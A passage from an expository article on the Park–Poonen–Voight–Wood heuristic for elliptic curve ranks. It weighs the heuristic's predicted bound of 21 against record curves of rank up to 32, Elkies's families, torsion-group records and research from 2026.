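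For r = 22, the expected number of curves with heights between H and 2H is about H^(−1/24). Each doubling of H multiplies this number by 2^(−1/24), or about 0.97, so the expected numbers for successive doublings form a geometric series with a finite sum. It follows that, with probability 1, only finitely many matrices have a kernel of dimension 22 or more. For r = 21, the expected number stays the same from one doubling to the next at this level of precision, so the model does not determine whether rank 21 occurs infinitely often. In the model, the highest rank that occurs infinitely often should therefore be 20 or 21.

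If only finitely many curves have rank above 21, then ranks are bounded, because one of those curves has the highest rank. But the model does not predict what that rank is.

The number 21 also depends on the estimate Xⁿ = H^(1/12). If the estimate were Xⁿ = H^(1/15), the same calculation would give 26. So infinitely many curves of rank at least 22 would refute the published prediction, but not the idea that ranks are bounded. According to Mark Watkins, an earlier heuristic by Andrew Granville, which counts whole-number points instead of using matrices, also leads to 21.

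Park and colleagues tested the model on random curves, assuming some standard conjectures. At heights around 10¹⁰, 17.3% of the curves had an even rank of 2 or more, and at heights around 10¹⁵ the share was 15.1%. The simplest version of the model's formula gives 19.2% and 11.9%. The observed share falls more slowly than the formula predicts, although the last sample had only 5,028 curves and an error of about 1.4 percentage points. These heights are also far smaller than those of the record curves.

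### The record curves and the prediction

The curves of rank at least 30, 31 and 32 do not contradict the heuristic, because it allows finitely many exceptions. Elkies's curve of rank at least 28 was already known when the heuristic was proposed. But the model also gives probabilities, and the record curves look much less compatible with those.

At the height of #273, H^(1/24) is about 160 million, so each additional unit of rank should make curves about 160 million times rarer. Setting r = 30 in H^((21−r)/24) gives an expected count of about 10⁻⁷⁴ curves around that height. The same calculation gives about 10⁻⁵⁰ for the rank 28 curve of 2006. If the formula were accurate at these heights, the rank 28 curve would have been overwhelming evidence against the model.

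The formula is also far off for small curves, but in the opposite direction. Summing the probabilities H^(−21/24) over all elliptic curves gives roughly ten curves of rank at least 22, about half of them with heights below 100 million. No curve that small has a rank close to 22. The published result includes an unspecified correction to the exponent, which tends to zero as H grows but can be large at any height people can search. The correction would have to be about 9/24 at the height of curve #273 to make such a curve unsurprising.

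Each lower bound on the rank from 22 to 32 has at least one known curve, and some have several. The total already exceeds the ten or so that the uncorrected formula gives. The leaderboard numbers do not show how many known curves have rank above 21, but any finite number is compatible with the prediction. Still, a large number suggests that the model is of little use for curves within reach of a search, which makes it harder to trust for larger ones.

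### Special families

Elkies objected that the heuristic is not convincing until it also predicts the ranks in the families that record hunters search. Park and colleagues accept the objection and suggest a refined heuristic, in which a curve from a family of rank r₀ should have rank r₀ + s about as often as an arbitrary curve of the same height has rank s.

Elkies's family of rank 17 provides a test. There are about T² fractions t with numerator and denominator up to T. The coefficients A and B have degrees 8 and 12 in t, so H grows like T²⁴ and H^(1/24) grows like T. The refinement then gives about

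T² · T^(−(s−1)) = T^(3−s)

fibres of rank at least 17 + s. There should be infinitely many of rank at least 19 and only finitely many above rank 20.

The prediction for rank 19 fits what is known about the family. One of Elkies's quadratic conditions holds for about T values of t and raises the rank to at least 18. If the parity conjecture is true and half of these fibres have odd rank, then about T/2 have rank at least 19, which matches the power of T in the formula. But for rank 28, the formula predicts about T⁻⁸ fibres, or 10⁻³² when T is 10,000, yet Elkies found one within that range. Allowing for the 17 inherited points is therefore not enough to explain the record curves.

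For each torsion group, the model predicts a rank that only finitely many curves exceed, so curves with torsion points provide further tests. The table compares these predictions with the ranks known to occur infinitely often when the paper appeared, and with the records for single curves after Elkies and Klagsbrun's 2020 search.

| Order of cyclic torsion group | Predicted limit for all but finitely many curves | Known for infinitely many curves | Record for one curve |
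|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 19 | 28 |
| 2 | 13 | 11 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 (8 in the March 2020 preprint) |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Every row of the table has individual curves that exceed the predicted limit, but no infinite set that does. The known infinite sets come closest to contradicting the prediction for the torsion group of order 6, where they already reach the limit. Infinitely many curves of rank 6 with this torsion group would contradict it.

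Special families exceed the limit of 21 over some larger number systems. Tetsuji Shioda proved that y² = x³ + t³⁶⁰ + 1 has rank 68 if the points may have complex coefficients. The coefficients of these points all lie in one number field, so infinitely many curves over that field have rank at least 68. Park and colleagues still think each number field could have its own bound.

Nobody has found a family over the rational numbers whose rank exceeds the heuristic's limit of 21. Geometry alone does not rule one out, since the geometric bound on a family's rank, 10d − 2, is 28 when d = 3. A family of rank 22 over Q(t) would be stronger evidence against the heuristic than any record curve, because infinitely many of its fibres would have rank at least 22.

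### What changed in 2026

The highest rank proved to occur infinitely often is still 19. *Prime values of linear forms and a quadratic form* (November 2026) cites Elkies's result as the most recent advance. If the parity conjecture is true and infinitely many of Elkies's curves of rank at least 19 have even rank, infinitely many have rank at least 20, which would still agree with the heuristic.

Proved upper limits on how common high ranks are do not settle whether ranks are bounded either, because even a very small proportion of all elliptic curves can contain infinitely many curves. In *Upper bounds for moments of analytic ranks of elliptic curves*, Phillips and Sharma (2026) bound the proportion of curves whose analytic rank exceeds a given number, assuming GRH for the L-functions of elliptic curves and for related functions called symmetric square L-functions.

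The records for single curves have changed much more. In 2020, after a vast search that beat old records by at most 1, Elkies and Klagsbrun wrote that the growth of ranks "might indeed peter out at some point". They considered their new curves limited evidence, at best, that ranks are unbounded. Since then the overall record has risen from 28 to 32, and the record for curves with one nontrivial torsion point has risen from 20 to 22.

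These results weaken the case for a ceiling near the ranks known in 2020, and the long wait at rank 28 no longer looks like evidence that higher ranks do not exist. But the 2020 argument compared the gain in rank with the size of the search, and nobody has published enough about the 2026 searches to repeat that comparison. The new curves are only weak evidence that ranks are unbounded, because they could all belong to a finite set of exceptions.

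None of Park, Poonen, Voight and Wood appears to have commented publicly on the heuristic since August 2026. Bischoff, reporting on the two curves found with Claude, still described whether ranks have a limit as a key open question.
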